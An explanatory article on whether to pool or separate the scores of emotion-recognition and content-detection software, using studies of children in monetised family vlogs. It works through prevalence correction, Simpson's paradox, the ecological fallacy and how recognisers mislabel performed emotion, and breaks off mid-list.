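# Pooling or separating cases in affect recognition and content detection: contextual flattening and pattern detection

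## What is the choice between pooling cases and keeping them apart?

Affect recognition software assigns emotion labels or scores to people based on their face, voice, body or words. Content detection software flags material of a given kind, such as nudity or hate speech. Researchers, platforms and regulators use both to measure what happens across collections of recordings too large for anyone to watch. Before they can report a figure, they have to choose a unit of analysis, which is the thing they count or score, such as a frame, a video, a channel, a person or an account. Then they have to decide whether to pool the scores or keep them apart. Pooling (aggregation) combines the scores of many units into one figure, as if the units were comparable. Separating (disaggregation) means reporting or judging units, or groups of units, one by one.

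Pooling cases can discard the circumstances that give a signal its meaning, an error called contextual flattening. Keeping them apart can make instances of a shared problem look like unrelated personal cases, which is called over-individualisation.

### A request to count children in family vlogs

*From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues, 2026) starts from a journalist's request to Martinez Pandiani to analyse one year of videos from a very successful Dutch family vlog channel, where parents publish their household's daily life and earn money from the views. The journalist wanted to know how often the children appear on screen (as evidence of possible labour exploitation), which emotions they display (psychological exposure), and how often "sensitive" scenes with partial nudity occur (the risk of sexualisation). The numbers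 were meant to support a push for stricter regulation. In June 2026 the Dutch cabinet wanted to make it a crime to use children under 16 in family videos made for income, according to NPO Radio 1's *Stand.nl* (2026).

The three counts are not equally suited to pooling. Adding up children's appearances across videos loses fairly little, because a child on screen counts the same whether the video shows a prank or breakfast. Pooling frightened faces loses more, because a frightened face means one thing in a prank and another in a hospital corridor. Nudity falls between the two, since a detector can correctly identify bare skin without determining whether the scene is a cause for concern.

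### How the software gets from a recording to a figure

A model trained on labelled examples takes an image, a stretch of sound or a piece of text and gives it a score for each label, say 0.7 for "fear". A rule then turns the scores into a decision. Usually the rule is a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.9, and any score above it counts as a detection, though some programs take whichever label scores highest.

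*Hybrid Models for Facial Emotion Recognition in Children* (2023) describes how one recogniser works. The program crops each frame of a video to the face and computes how the image moves from one frame to the next. It groups the results in batches of 30 frames, feeds the cropped faces and the motion into two separate neural networks, and produces one output for each ten-second window. At ordinary video speeds a window holds a few hundred frames, so the software has already done a good deal of pooling before a researcher adds anything up.

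Content detection follows the same order with different labels. Some detectors are classifiers built for a single purpose. Others work by prompting a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, with a written question. *Neglected Risks* (2025) proposes this method for finding pictures of children in image datasets so they can be removed.

Setting a detector's threshold means choosing which mistakes to accept. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues point out that a nudity detector with a threshold of 0.9 may miss ordinary but sensitive scenes of bathing or potty training. A lower threshold catches those scenes but also flags more harmless caregiving as suspect.

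Three numbers describe the mistakes, and a small real count is enough to define them. Wei, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem*, used software to score YouTube videos for signs of child exploitation, working from titles, thumbnails and descriptions. ("Kidfluencers" are children who feature in monetised videos.) To check the scores, three people labelled 107 of the videos by hand. The rates that the researchers published imply the following counts at a threshold of 0.5:

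| | Software flagged | Software did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judged exploitative | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| People judged not exploitative | 23 | 34 | 57 |
| Total | 71 | 36 | 107 |

Prevalence is the share of units that are true cases, here 50 of 107, or 47%. Sensitivity, which Wei and colleagues call recall, is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 48 of 50, or 96%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags, here 23 of 57, or 40%. Pooling all the flags and reporting them as prevalence would give 71 of 107, or 66%, which is nearly twenty points too high even though the detector misses only two true cases.

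In that definition, the annotators' judgments determine which items "really are cases", and Wei and colleagues report that the annotators applied different standards. One tended to rate family game nights as low-risk, while another saw children performing for the camera. The agreement check gave only three videos to more than one annotator, which is too few to establish much.

The same audit reports error rates for a threshold of 0.5, but its headline result, that 26.5% of 4,208 videos were exploitative, uses a threshold of 0.7. A higher threshold can only lower both sensitivity and the false positive rate, but the researchers don't report by how much, so it is hard to say whether 26.5% is too high or too low.

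### One recording, several figures

Even with a perfect detector, researchers must still choose what to divide by. In an invented ten-minute vlog, the software samples one frame a second, 600 in all, and finds a child in 150 of them. The elder of two siblings appears in 140 frames, the younger in 20, and both together in 10. The channel published 20 videos that year, 12 of them with a child. It is one of 40 channels in its genre, 38 of which show a child at some point.

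| Unit | What the figure answers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | How much of this video has a child in it? | 25% |
| Video | Does this video show a child? | Yes |
| Channel | How many of the channel's videos show a child? | 60% |
| Person | How much of this video does each child appear in? | 23% for the elder, 3% for the younger |
| Genre | How many family vlog channels ever show a child? | 95% |

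All of these are correct. A campaigner for regulation would probably pick 95%, and the parents would point to the 3%.

The spread is wider for emotions. Suppose the younger child screams for ten seconds during a prank and a recogniser labels those ten frames "fear". Those frames make up under 2% of the video but half of the frames in which this child appears. Readers would picture a cheerful video from the first figure alone or a terrified child from the second, and in either case they wouldn't know about the prank.

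Published studies also switch between these levels, sometimes without much warning. Dreyer, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Depictions of Babies and Toddlers in Monetized Social Media Profiles*, examined 201 German-language family influencers, who run 359 profiles on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The analysis of how the children appear covered 10,095 posts containing 156,362 scenes. Children feature in 44% of the posts and are identifiable in about a third. heise online's *Family Influencing* reports from the same study that, among the top 25 influencers, over 52% of profiles contain identifiable depictions of children. Fame may explain some of the increase from a third to a half, but the unit has changed as well as the group. If a single recognisable post is enough to count a profile, the percentage will be higher for profiles than for posts at any level of fame.

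*Likes auf Kosten der Kinder* (NLM, 2026), a press release from the Lower Saxony media authority, which helped to commission the study, applies the fraction to yet another unit. It reports that a third of *influencers* show children recognisably, as do half of those with larger profiles. This figure and the one for posts may well both be true, since Dreyer and colleagues also found that over two-thirds of influencers take some measure to hide children's identities. But the two figures call for different responses. A third of posts could come from nearly all influencers being careless now and then, in which case advice to parents might help, or from a minority who never hide children's identities, in which case a regulator would want to know which ones.

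The kidfluencer audit similarly gives two different figures from the same data, depending on whether videos or channels are counted. About a quarter of the videos crossed the software's threshold for exploitative content. But 47 of the 56 channels had both flagged and unflagged videos, so at least 84% of channels had published a flagged video.

### The trade-off

Martinez Pandiani and colleagues treat the decision whether to add subjects up or take them as distinct cases as "a trade-off between contextual flattening and pattern detection". Pattern detection means finding a regularity across units that no single unit shows. They give one example for each side:

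- In emotion recognition, pooling across videos presumes that the videos are comparable, and so may misinterpret performed emotion in "prank" videos. (Performed emotion is emotional display for an audience, whether or not the person also feels it.)
- In the detection of sensitive content, separating risks presenting a systemic issue, such as a pattern of nudity across channels, as idiosyncratic.

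Their summary table presents the same tension as flattening against over-individualisation. This seems clearer than the first version because it compares two errors rather than an error and a benefit.

A recogniser that labels a staged scream as fear makes its mistake on the individual frame, before any pooling. Once the results are pooled, nobody can catch the mistake. Someone watching the video can discount the label because they see the title, the hidden camera and the laughing afterwards, but that context is missing for someone who reads only that fear occupies 4% of frames across 300 videos. Keeping the videos apart doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a spreadsheet with one fear score per video contains the same misreadings. Somebody still has to watch the videos to find them.

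A nudity detector may classify every scene correctly, but people can still miss a pattern across channels when they review its flags one at a time. A reviewer who sees one bath scene on one channel has no reason to suspect anything beyond one family's poor judgement, and neither does the reviewer of the next channel.

I don't think the argument supports a rule that emotion scores should be kept apart and nudity flags pooled, even though the examples come from different tasks. Neither task fits that division neatly.

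Adding up nudity flags also flattens context, since a nappy change and a posed swimsuit picture each count as one. But keeping emotion scores separate can hide a pattern. A child who looks upset in one video may be having a bad day, but if the same child looks upset in forty, there may be a problem that no single video reveals.

Pooling cases can reveal a pattern that no single case shows. In the kidfluencer audit, Wei and colleagues compared flagged videos with unflagged ones from the same channel and found that the flagged ones drew 32.8% more views on average, with an advantage in 36 of 47 channels. No family could learn this from its own channel, where a popular video might owe its success to luck or the season. The pattern may come from viewers' tastes or from YouTube's recommendations. The average also includes 11 channels where flagged videos had no such advantage, and someone who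 judged one of those families by the pooled figure would be wrong about the incentive it faces.

The audit's instructions to the software list pranks among the signs that a child is performing for the camera, because the researchers wanted to find performance. An emotion recogniser would be wrong to read a staged scream as real emotion, but the audit correctly counts it as performance. So whether prank videos are comparable with other videos depends on the research question as much as on the videos.

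### What the team did

The ethics board encouraged the Dutch team to sample more broadly than the one channel in the request. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues settled on four channels because studying a single channel would concentrate scrutiny on a few identifiable children, while sampling all Dutch family vlogs would put many more families through automated screening.

They chose the four by engagement because they thought regulation should focus on what platforms elevate and reward. They acknowledged that heavily watched channels can be mistaken for the norm of the genre. The German figures suggest that this selection would overstate how often children are identifiable, since children were identifiable particularly often on accounts with a large reach. Figures from these four channels could be evidence about successful family vlogs, but rather weak evidence about family vlogs in general.

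Of the journalist's three counts, the team took only child presence into implementation. The design works on sampled frames:

1. A detector looks for people in the frame and keeps those it scores above 0.9.
2. A second model, which its developers tuned on images of faces, labels each person "minor" or "adult", whichever is more probable. There is no further threshold, so a bare majority for "minor" counts as much as near-certainty.
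3. The frame counts as showing a child if any person in it is a minor.

The team decided against identifying individual children because that would have required an archive of minors' faces. As a result, the design would yield the 25% in the invented vlog above but not the 23% and the 3%, so it could not show that one sibling works far more than the other. The face model may also miss children who look away from the camera, because a model tuned on faces has little to detect in such frames. The researchers note that these children still count as present for a claim about labour. They planned to check 5,000 frames by hand, which should reveal how often this happens.

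For presence, the team pooled by video and by channel and recorded each video's content type, but acknowledged the limits of this approach. The record would let them split the totals again, for example into pranks and everything else, and keeping that option is one of the things they recommend to other researchers. They planned to publish only channel-level totals, without the channels' names.

The team deliberately halted the project before inference, the stage at which the models would have run on the videos, to reflect on how the measurement might affect the children, which is the paper's larger subject. The paper therefore reports no counts of child presence, and the team had not yet done the planned 5,000-frame check.

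The authors state that they examine how choices of method affect people and do not assess accuracy or bias, and the paper reports no error rates. They argue for the trade-off without measuring it, and both examples are hypothetical. The team did not run an emotion recogniser on a prank video or count nudity across channels. The reasoning is plausible, but it does not show how often a recogniser mistakes staged fear for distress, or how much such mistakes would change a pooled figure.

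## What must be true for an average over videos or people to mean something?

How far misread pranks distort a pooled score depends on how often the detector errs in pranks, how often it errs elsewhere, and how many pranks there are. Anyone who has those numbers can work out the distortion with simple arithmetic. For a pooled score to mean what readers take it to mean, three conditions have to hold:

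- The label means the same thing in every unit. If "distress" covers both frightened children and children acting frightened, the total mixes two things.
- The detector's error rates are equal across strata. (A stratum is a group of units that share a relevant feature, such as all prank videos.) Where the rates differ, the error is differential.
- The analyst knows the mix of strata, or the mix makes no difference to the answer.

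Statisticians call comparable units exchangeable, meaning that someone who hasn't yet seen the results would have no reason to expect anything different from one unit than from another. Two breakfast videos from the same channel are probably exchangeable, but a breakfast video and a prank are not if the detector raises more false alarms in pranks. Two pranks may still be exchangeable with each other, so it often helps to sort units into strata before pooling them.

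An analyst can correct for differences in error rates if they are known, and can reweight the mix of videos or people if that is known. Neither step helps when a label's meaning changes from video to video, because then there is no single true share to recover.

### From the flagged share to the true share

Call the true share of distress videos p and the share that the detector flags q. With Se for sensitivity and FPR for the false positive rate, real cases contribute Se·p to the flagged share and non-cases contribute FPR·(1 − p). Together:

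q = Se·p + FPR·(1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives q = FPR + (Se − FPR)·p, and solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − FPR) / (Se − FPR)

Subtracting FPR removes the flags the detector would raise if there were no cases. Dividing by Se − FPR then scales the remainder up to an estimate of the share of true cases. The correction comes from medicine, where *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

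The formula fails when Se equals FPR, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The detector then flags cases and non-cases at the same rate, so the share it flags doesn't depend on how common distress is.

If a detector's error rates are the same on every channel, the raw shares of flagged videos are inaccurate but still rank the channels correctly. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a true gap of 10 percentage points between two channels appears as a gap of 7.5 points. Someone who only wants to know which channel has more distress therefore doesn't need to correct the shares.

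### Two channels with the same amount of distress

In an invented example, real distress appears in 5% of everyday videos and 5% of prank videos. A detector catches 80% of these cases in both types. It wrongly flags 5% of everyday videos without distress but 40% of such pranks, because it classifies staged screams as real distress. The 40% is an assumption, but not a far-fetched one, since the software in the kidfluencer audit had the same false positive rate for exploitation.

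The formula gives the share of each type that the detector flags:

- Everyday videos: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0875, or 8.75%
- Pranks: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.42, or 42%

Channel A has 90 everyday videos and 10 pranks, and channel B has 40 and 60. These are the flags to expect on average:

| | Flags in everyday videos | Flags in pranks | Flagged share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
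| Channel A | 7.9 | 4.2 | 12.1% | 5% |
| Channel B | 3.5 | 25.2 | 28.7% | 5% |

Channel B appears to have more than twice as much distress as channel A, when all it has more of is pranks.

Suppose the developers tested the detector only on everyday videos, and an analyst uses their error rates to correct the figure for channel B. The corrected figure is (0.287 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.316, or 31.6%, which is further from the truth than the raw figure. The same correction lowers channel A to 9.4%, so the false gap between the channels grows from 17 points to 22. Channel B's figure rises because the analyst subtracts far too few false alarms and then divides the remainder by 0.75, which enlarges it.

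Correcting each type of video with its own error rates removes the gap. The corrected rate is (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05 for everyday videos and (0.42 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.05 for pranks, so any mix of the two also averages 5%.

The estimate for pranks is sensitive to small errors, though. If the analyst had measured their false positive rate as 36% instead of 40%, the corrected share would be 13.6%, and at 44% it would be minus 5.6%. A small error in either Se or FPR changes the estimate more when the difference between them is smaller.

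### More videos make the wrong answer more precise

A large sample reduces random error, which comes from the luck of which videos were sampled, but people often expect it to smooth out a detector's mistakes as well. When the detector's error rates are known exactly, Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as q(1 − q) / (n(Se − FPR)²), where n is the number of videos. Using a hundred times as many videos therefore makes the margin of error ten times smaller.

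The table applies this to channel A. The analyst still uses the error rates for everyday videos, and the channel still has nine everyday videos for every prank.

| Videos | Corrected share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.4% | 0.9% to 17.9% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% | 8.6% to 10.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4% | 9.3% to 9.5% |

The range is wide enough to include the true 5% with 100 videos, but too narrow with 10,000. With a million, the analyst can be almost certain of a figure that is nearly double the true one.

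In practice, researchers estimate the error rates too, from a sample that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty that more unlabelled videos can't remove. Edwards and colleagues give an example from an East African health survey, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its false positive rate at 3.1%. Correcting for these rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

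About four-fifths of the variance behind that standard error comes from having only 32 people without HIV in the validation study. If the survey had tested a million people instead of 225, the standard error would still be about 3.3 points. Similarly, a team with thousands of scored videos and a few dozen hand-checked ones would usually gain more from checking another hundred by hand than from downloading another hundred thousand.

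### Error rates borrowed from somewhere else

The correction works only if the error rates hold for the data at hand. The kidfluencer audit's sensitivity of 96% and false positive rate of 40% come from a different threshold than its headline figure of 26.5%, so using them to correct that figure would give the impossible result that about minus 24% of videos are exploitative. A mismatch can also produce a plausible figure, such as the 31.6% for channel B, which is just as wrong.

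An analyst doesn't always need separate error rates for each group. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) found that if the labelled sample is a simple random sample of the target population, a single overall set of error rates gives a prevalence estimate with little bias, even when the rates vary between groups. This works because the sample contains the groups in the right proportions.

The two invented channels together have 130 everyday videos and 70 pranks, which makes the overall false positive rate 17.25% and the overall flagged share 20.4%. The correction gives the right overall figure, 5%. Applying the same overall rate to each channel gives minus 8.2% for channel A and 18.2% for channel B. So a random sample of all the videos is enough to estimate one total, but not to rank the channels.

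*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this going wrong with real data, where a language model acts as a judge and marks other models' answers as right or wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same correction formula for such judges' verdicts. Because hand-labelling is expensive, researchers may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model it marks.

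Fiedler tested this by having two judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. He summarised each judge's quality as Se − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when marking the first model's answers and 0.09 when marking the second's. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident but wrong estimate of which model was better. On mathematics questions, where the judges were more consistent, the estimates were relatively accurate. In Fiedler's simulations, correcting with shared error rates was worse than not correcting at all when judge quality differed enough between the models.

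This experiment shows that error rates can vary enough in practice to reverse a comparison, even between two sets of answers to the same questions. The judges were marking exam answers, so it doesn't show how much error rates vary for emotion or nudity.

### The mix can mislead even when every label is right

Suppose that people watch every video on two further channels and make no mistakes. Both channels have 200 videos, and these are the shares with real distress:

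| | Everyday videos | Pranks | All videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel C | 9 of 180 (5%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 15 of 200 (7.5%) |
| Channel D | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 32 of 160 (20%) | 33 of 200 (16.5%) |

Channel C has a higher rate of distress than channel D in both everyday videos and pranks, but channel D has the higher rate overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which combining subgroups removes or reverses a trend found within them. It happens here because pranks upset children more often than everyday videos do on both channels, and channel D makes eight times as many pranks as channel C.

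The right comparison depends on what the analyst wants to know. A regulator asking how often children on each channel are upset should use the overall rates, which are worse for channel D. A researcher asking which family handles a given kind of video more gently should compare within each type, where channel D does better. The analyst could also reweight both channels to the same mix of videos. With equal numbers of everyday videos and pranks, channel C would have a rate of 17.5% and channel D 11.25%.

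Reweighting by type of video isn't automatically fairer. The parents on channel D chose to film 160 pranks, and reweighting keeps that choice from counting against them. We can't use a statistical test to decide whether it should count.

### What holds for groups may not hold for their members

A related mistake, the ecological fallacy, is to infer how individuals behave from a pattern across groups. The classic demonstration is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). It used the 1930 United States census to correlate illiteracy with race and with foreign birth at three levels: nine large regions, the states, and individuals aged ten and over.

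| Correlation with illiteracy | Regions | States | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Being born abroad | −0.619 | −0.526 | 0.118 |

The regional correlation makes a weak relationship between race and illiteracy look almost perfect, and it reverses the relationship for foreign birth. About 10% of people born abroad were illiterate, against 3% of those born in the country, but regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy because immigrants tended to settle where the native population was more literate. Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong data for the states, but their corrected state-level correlation for foreign birth was still negative, at −0.46.

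Regional and individual correlations can differ because regional percentages don't show how many people belong to both groups. In New England, 76,000 residents were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Given only those totals, anywhere from none to all 76,000 of the Black residents could have been illiterate. The census table lists 4,000, but the correlation between regional percentages would be the same for any number in that range.

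Channel averages can also hide differences between videos. If channels that post more pranks also have more distress, all of the extra distress could be in their everyday videos. The kidfluencer audit avoided this problem by comparing the views of flagged and unflagged videos from the same channel. An inspector who only has to decide which channels to visit can still use a correlation across channels.

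The gap between group and individual also appears in data collected from the same people over time. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, borrow an example from typing. Faster typists make fewer errors than slower ones because they are more practised, but any one typist makes more errors when typing faster.

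To see how common such gaps are, Fisher and colleagues reanalysed five datasets in which people had rated their feelings many times, and a sixth from a sleep study that recorded heart activity. Each dataset can be laid out as a grid with a row for each occasion and a column for each person. Correlating two variables along a row shows how they relate across people at one moment, as a one-off survey would, while correlating them down a column shows how they relate within one person over time.

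In one dataset, 78 people, 43 of them with an anxiety disorder or depression, answered questions on their phones four times a day for 30 days. Across people, the correlation between worry and low mood averaged 0.71. Within people, it averaged 0.40 and ranged from −0.11 to 0.89 between individuals. For fear and avoiding activities, the correlation averaged 0.46 across people and 0.23 within them, and some people showed no relationship.

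The other datasets were less dramatic. The average correlation roughly agreed between the two levels in four of nine comparisons and disagreed in five. In all nine, the correlations varied two to four times as much between individuals as between group snapshots. (The abstract calls this a difference in variance, but the figures are standard deviations.)

That last comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because the spread between group snapshots measures how much the result for the same people shifts from one occasion to the next, not how much people differ from one another. The spread between individuals is better evidence by itself. For worry and low mood it was 0.22, while chance alone would produce roughly 0.07 with about 130 answers per person, so most of the spread probably reflects real differences between people.

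Fisher and colleagues conclude that group findings carry over to individuals only if the process is "ergodic", meaning that it is the same for everyone and stable over time. Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* (2019), reply that this condition is too strict. Group and individual findings can match once researchers account for the relevant differences, which they call "conditional equivalence". Randomised trials partly achieve this by design, because a treatment effect that is stable over time can describe the average person.

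The reply is sound, and it does for people what the two-channel example did for videos. The difficulty is knowing which differences matter. "Prank" is an obvious stratum, but *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* points out that researchers often don't know which characteristics should define subgroups of people. In one study it describes, which followed 30 people, the link between mood and the stress hormone cortisol varied greatly between them, although mood disorders are associated with higher cortisol on average.

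McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) argue that psychologists often report only group-level results even when their experiments would let them examine individuals. A study of family vlogs that found more fearful faces in the most watched videos would be open to the same criticism if it reported only that overall result. The result could hold for the whole collection even if one child looked no more frightened in those videos and another looked less frightened.

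### A right total from wrong labels

Wrong labels on individual videos don't have to make the total wrong. On channel B, 5 of the 100 videos show real distress. The detector flags 4 of them, along with about 25 videos that don't, so about 86% of its flags are wrong. An analyst who knows the error rates for everyday videos and for pranks can still recover the correct 5%. But the flags are a very poor guide to which videos show real distress, and nobody should confront a family because of a single flag.

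*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) supports using such imperfect tools. In its simulations, even biased classifiers that predicted poorly were useful when researchers combined them with suitable hand-labelled data and a method of error correction. According to the paper, publishing a classifier's F1 score, as researchers commonly do, offers little protection against this bias. F1 combines the share of cases caught and the share of flags that are right into one number, but the correction above needs Se and FPR separately, for each stratum where they differ.

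Raw totals can also be right by luck. If 20% of everyday videos showed distress, the detector in the example would miss 4 in every 100 videos and wrongly flag another 4, so the flagged share would be exactly 20%. A team that tested it on such a collection might well decide that the detector's totals need no correction. But the same detector would flag 8.75% of videos if the true share were 5%, and 42.5% if it were 50%.

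## Why does affect recognition misread performed emotion?

The invented detector in the two-channel example raised false alarms eight times as often in pranks as in everyday videos. That gap was an assumption, but there is good reason to expect a similar one in practice. Developers train affect recognition software on labels that mostly record how a face looks to other people, and a performer is trying to make a face look a certain way. When a child convincingly pretends to be terrified, the software should output "fear", because the people who labelled its training data would have chosen that label.

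The software does the task its developers set, so calling this a malfunction is slightly misleading. The mistake occurs when someone treats the output as a measurement of what the child felt.

### From a face to a score

A typical recogniser works in four steps, and a viewer who wanted to spot a performance would lose something useful at each.

The software starts by finding the face and cropping the picture to it, which leaves out the hidden camera, the brother laughing in the doorway and the word "prank" in the title. It may also leave out people whose faces are hard to see. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) built *GAViD*, a dataset of short YouTube clips for training software to judge the mood of groups, and dropped clips in which the faces of the visible group members weren't all clearly detectable. A rule like that would exclude a frightened child who hides behind a parent.

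Next, the software describes the face in numbers. The older method uses the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks an expression into numbered muscle movements called action units. Unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls the corners of the lips, and together they make a broad smile. Newer recognisers usually use features learned by a neural network. These features have no names and needn't correspond to muscle movements.

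The last part of the network, called the head, then converts these features into a score for each label. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026), an audit of recognisers on children's faces, attributes the gap it found to the head rather than the features. If that is right, software can capture a child's facial movements and still assign the wrong label.

Emotion recognition software usually gives scores that add up to 100%, so it has to divide them among its emotion labels whatever the picture shows. In 2005, such software scored the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry (Northeastern Global News, *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?*, 2026), but nobody can check these scores because they describe a painting.

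Finally, the program averages over frames. In a hypothetical 20-second clip, a child screams for 4 seconds and laughs for 16. The program scores the scream as 80% fear and 10% happiness, and the laughter as 5% fear and 90% happiness. The clip then averages 20% fear and 74% happiness, which doesn't describe any moment of it. The average would be the same if the child laughed first and screamed afterwards. But a viewer would probably take a scream followed by laughter for a prank that everyone enjoyed, and laughter followed by a scream for a game that went wrong.

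The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, a leading critic of the idea that emotions have fixed expressions, makes a similar point about statistical summaries of brain activity. She compares them to the average American family, which has 3.14 people even though no actual family is that size (Barrett, 2017).

Developers may train vision-language models on much the same labels, although these models seem to skip these steps because a user can show one a video and ask what somebody in it is feeling. *VidEmo* (2025), which presents a video model specialised in emotion, rewrites the annotations of public face datasets as questions and answers, and also draws samples from public emotion recognition datasets. Somebody still had to decide what each training face expressed, even though the model answers in sentences.

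### Whose judgement is the label?

In machine learning, the "ground truth" is the answer that a program has to reproduce to count as correct. Researchers can get one for emotions in several ways, and the choice changes the correct answer for a child who is only pretending to be scared:

| Where the label comes from | What it records | Label for a child who pretends to be scared |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to pose | The emotion the researcher asked for | Fear |
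| Observers | What onlookers thought they saw | Fear, if the acting is good |
| An event or film chosen to cause an emotion | What the researcher expected people to feel | No fear, since nothing frightening happened |
| The person's own report | What the person says they felt | Perhaps excitement, or boredom |

For YouTube videos of strangers, observers are usually the only practical source of emotion labels. Kumar and colleagues recruited 108 observers. Three of them labeled each five-second clip as happy, sad, fear, anger or neutral, and the researchers used the majority label. If all three disagreed, a fourth person voted, and the researchers discarded clips that still had no majority.

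The reported Cohen's kappa for the emotion labels is 0.65. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, so this is decent agreement. But the annotators were agreeing on how the emotion appeared, and three annotators who all mistake the same performance for real emotion agree perfectly. The annotators also recorded how intense the emotion was, whether people were being cooperative or hostile, and actions such as shouting or dancing. They did not record whether the scene was staged, so a model can't learn that from their labels.

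The dataset is also less useful for studying pranks because only 56 of its 5,091 clips are labeled "fear", compared with 2,428 labeled "happy". Even if the annotators had separated real from staged fear, there would be very few examples of either.

A short list of options can also create agreement. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) discusses a large meta-analysis of studies in which people matched faces to emotions. In 95% of those studies, participants had to choose from a small set of answers. Westerners picked the expected answer about 85% of the time, and people in cultures less similar to the United States about 72% of the time. Supporters of universal expressions treat these figures as evidence that faces carry emotional meanings everyone can recognise.

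Barrett argues that much of this result depends on the list of words people are given. Someone who must choose between "anger", "disgust", "fear", "happiness", "sadness" and "surprise" can't answer "groaning at a bad pun". When researchers remove the list, people's answers vary much more, and they may read a scowl as sadness, concentration, hunger or a wish to avoid company. The 85% is therefore a poor guide to what people see in a face without a list of possible answers, though this doesn't make it wrong. An annotator of family videos also has to pick one of the five words, even if they think "she's putting it on".

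Researchers also disagree about which emotions to list. Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, note that schemes range from six emotion categories to over twenty, while other researchers prefer a two-dimensional scale. Kumar and colleagues had to choose categories too, and they moved clips labelled "excitement" into "happy" and "frustrated" clips into "anger".

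*Labels and Emotions* gives a historical explanation for why such lists are so common. The psychology of emotional expression already used pictures of faces and emotion words, so it was well suited to machine learning techniques that need images and labels.

Scientists had hoped that machine learning would settle whether each emotion has its own expression, but in Barrett's view it hasn't. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020), a paper from her group, explains why. Researchers who train a classifier on labels assume that the labels name real categories, and the classifier can only show whether the data differ between them. A program could presumably learn to tell faces photographed in summer from faces photographed in winter, because people squint in the sun, but this wouldn't show that people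 have a distinct expression for each season.

An earlier study averaged a group's ratings of 34 emotions and matched individual brain patterns to those averages. In *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data with fewer assumptions about its structure. They did not find the original matches and instead found large differences between individuals.

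In the original study's defense, an analysis without labels seems more likely to miss a faint pattern, because people's brains differ in many ways unrelated to emotion. But this means that whether the pattern appears depends on the method, and the same could be true of patterns in faces.

### How closely faces follow feelings

If people's faces reliably showed what they felt, it wouldn't matter much that labels come from observers, because observers would usually be right. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence on six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found three weaknesses, which match the conditions for a meaningful average rather closely:

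- Limited reliability: people who feel an emotion often don't make the expected face. In the terms of the previous section, this is low sensitivity.
- Lack of specificity: people make the same face for other reasons, which means false positives.
- Limited generalisability: researchers haven't sufficiently documented how context and culture change the link, so an analyst can't assume that the error rates are the same everywhere.

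People scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, but the link is loose. In remarks that the Association for Psychological Science reproduced, Barrett said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they're angry, and that they often scowl when they aren't.

Suppose that someone is angry in 5% of a video's frames, and scowls in 30% of those frames and 10% of the others. (The 10% is invented.) A perfect scowl detector would find scowls in 11% of frames, but only about one in seven of those scowls would come from anger. The others might come from something like trying to read a menu without glasses. Northeastern Global News' *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI* reports Barrett's view that companies advertising anger detection really have software that can "probably detect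 scowling".

#### Professional actors in 604 photographs

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) is especially relevant to pranks because it is about performances. The photographer Howard Schatz had given well-known actors detailed scenarios, such as a biker coming out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle, and photographed their faces as they acted them out. The researchers used 604 of his 731 published photographs, leaving out those in which hands covered the face or the head was sharply tilted.

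The researchers proceeded in several steps:

1. They had 839 people read the scenarios without the photographs and rate how strongly each one evoked 13 emotions. The ratings determined which emotion a scenario belonged to, so the label came from the situation and not from the face.
2. Three experts coded the muscle movements by hand. The researchers had wanted to use software for this, but their certified coders found that it systematically miscoded some movements.
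3. They compared each pose with the expression that psychologists have proposed for the emotion. The match score is twice the number of action units the two share, divided by the total number of units in both.

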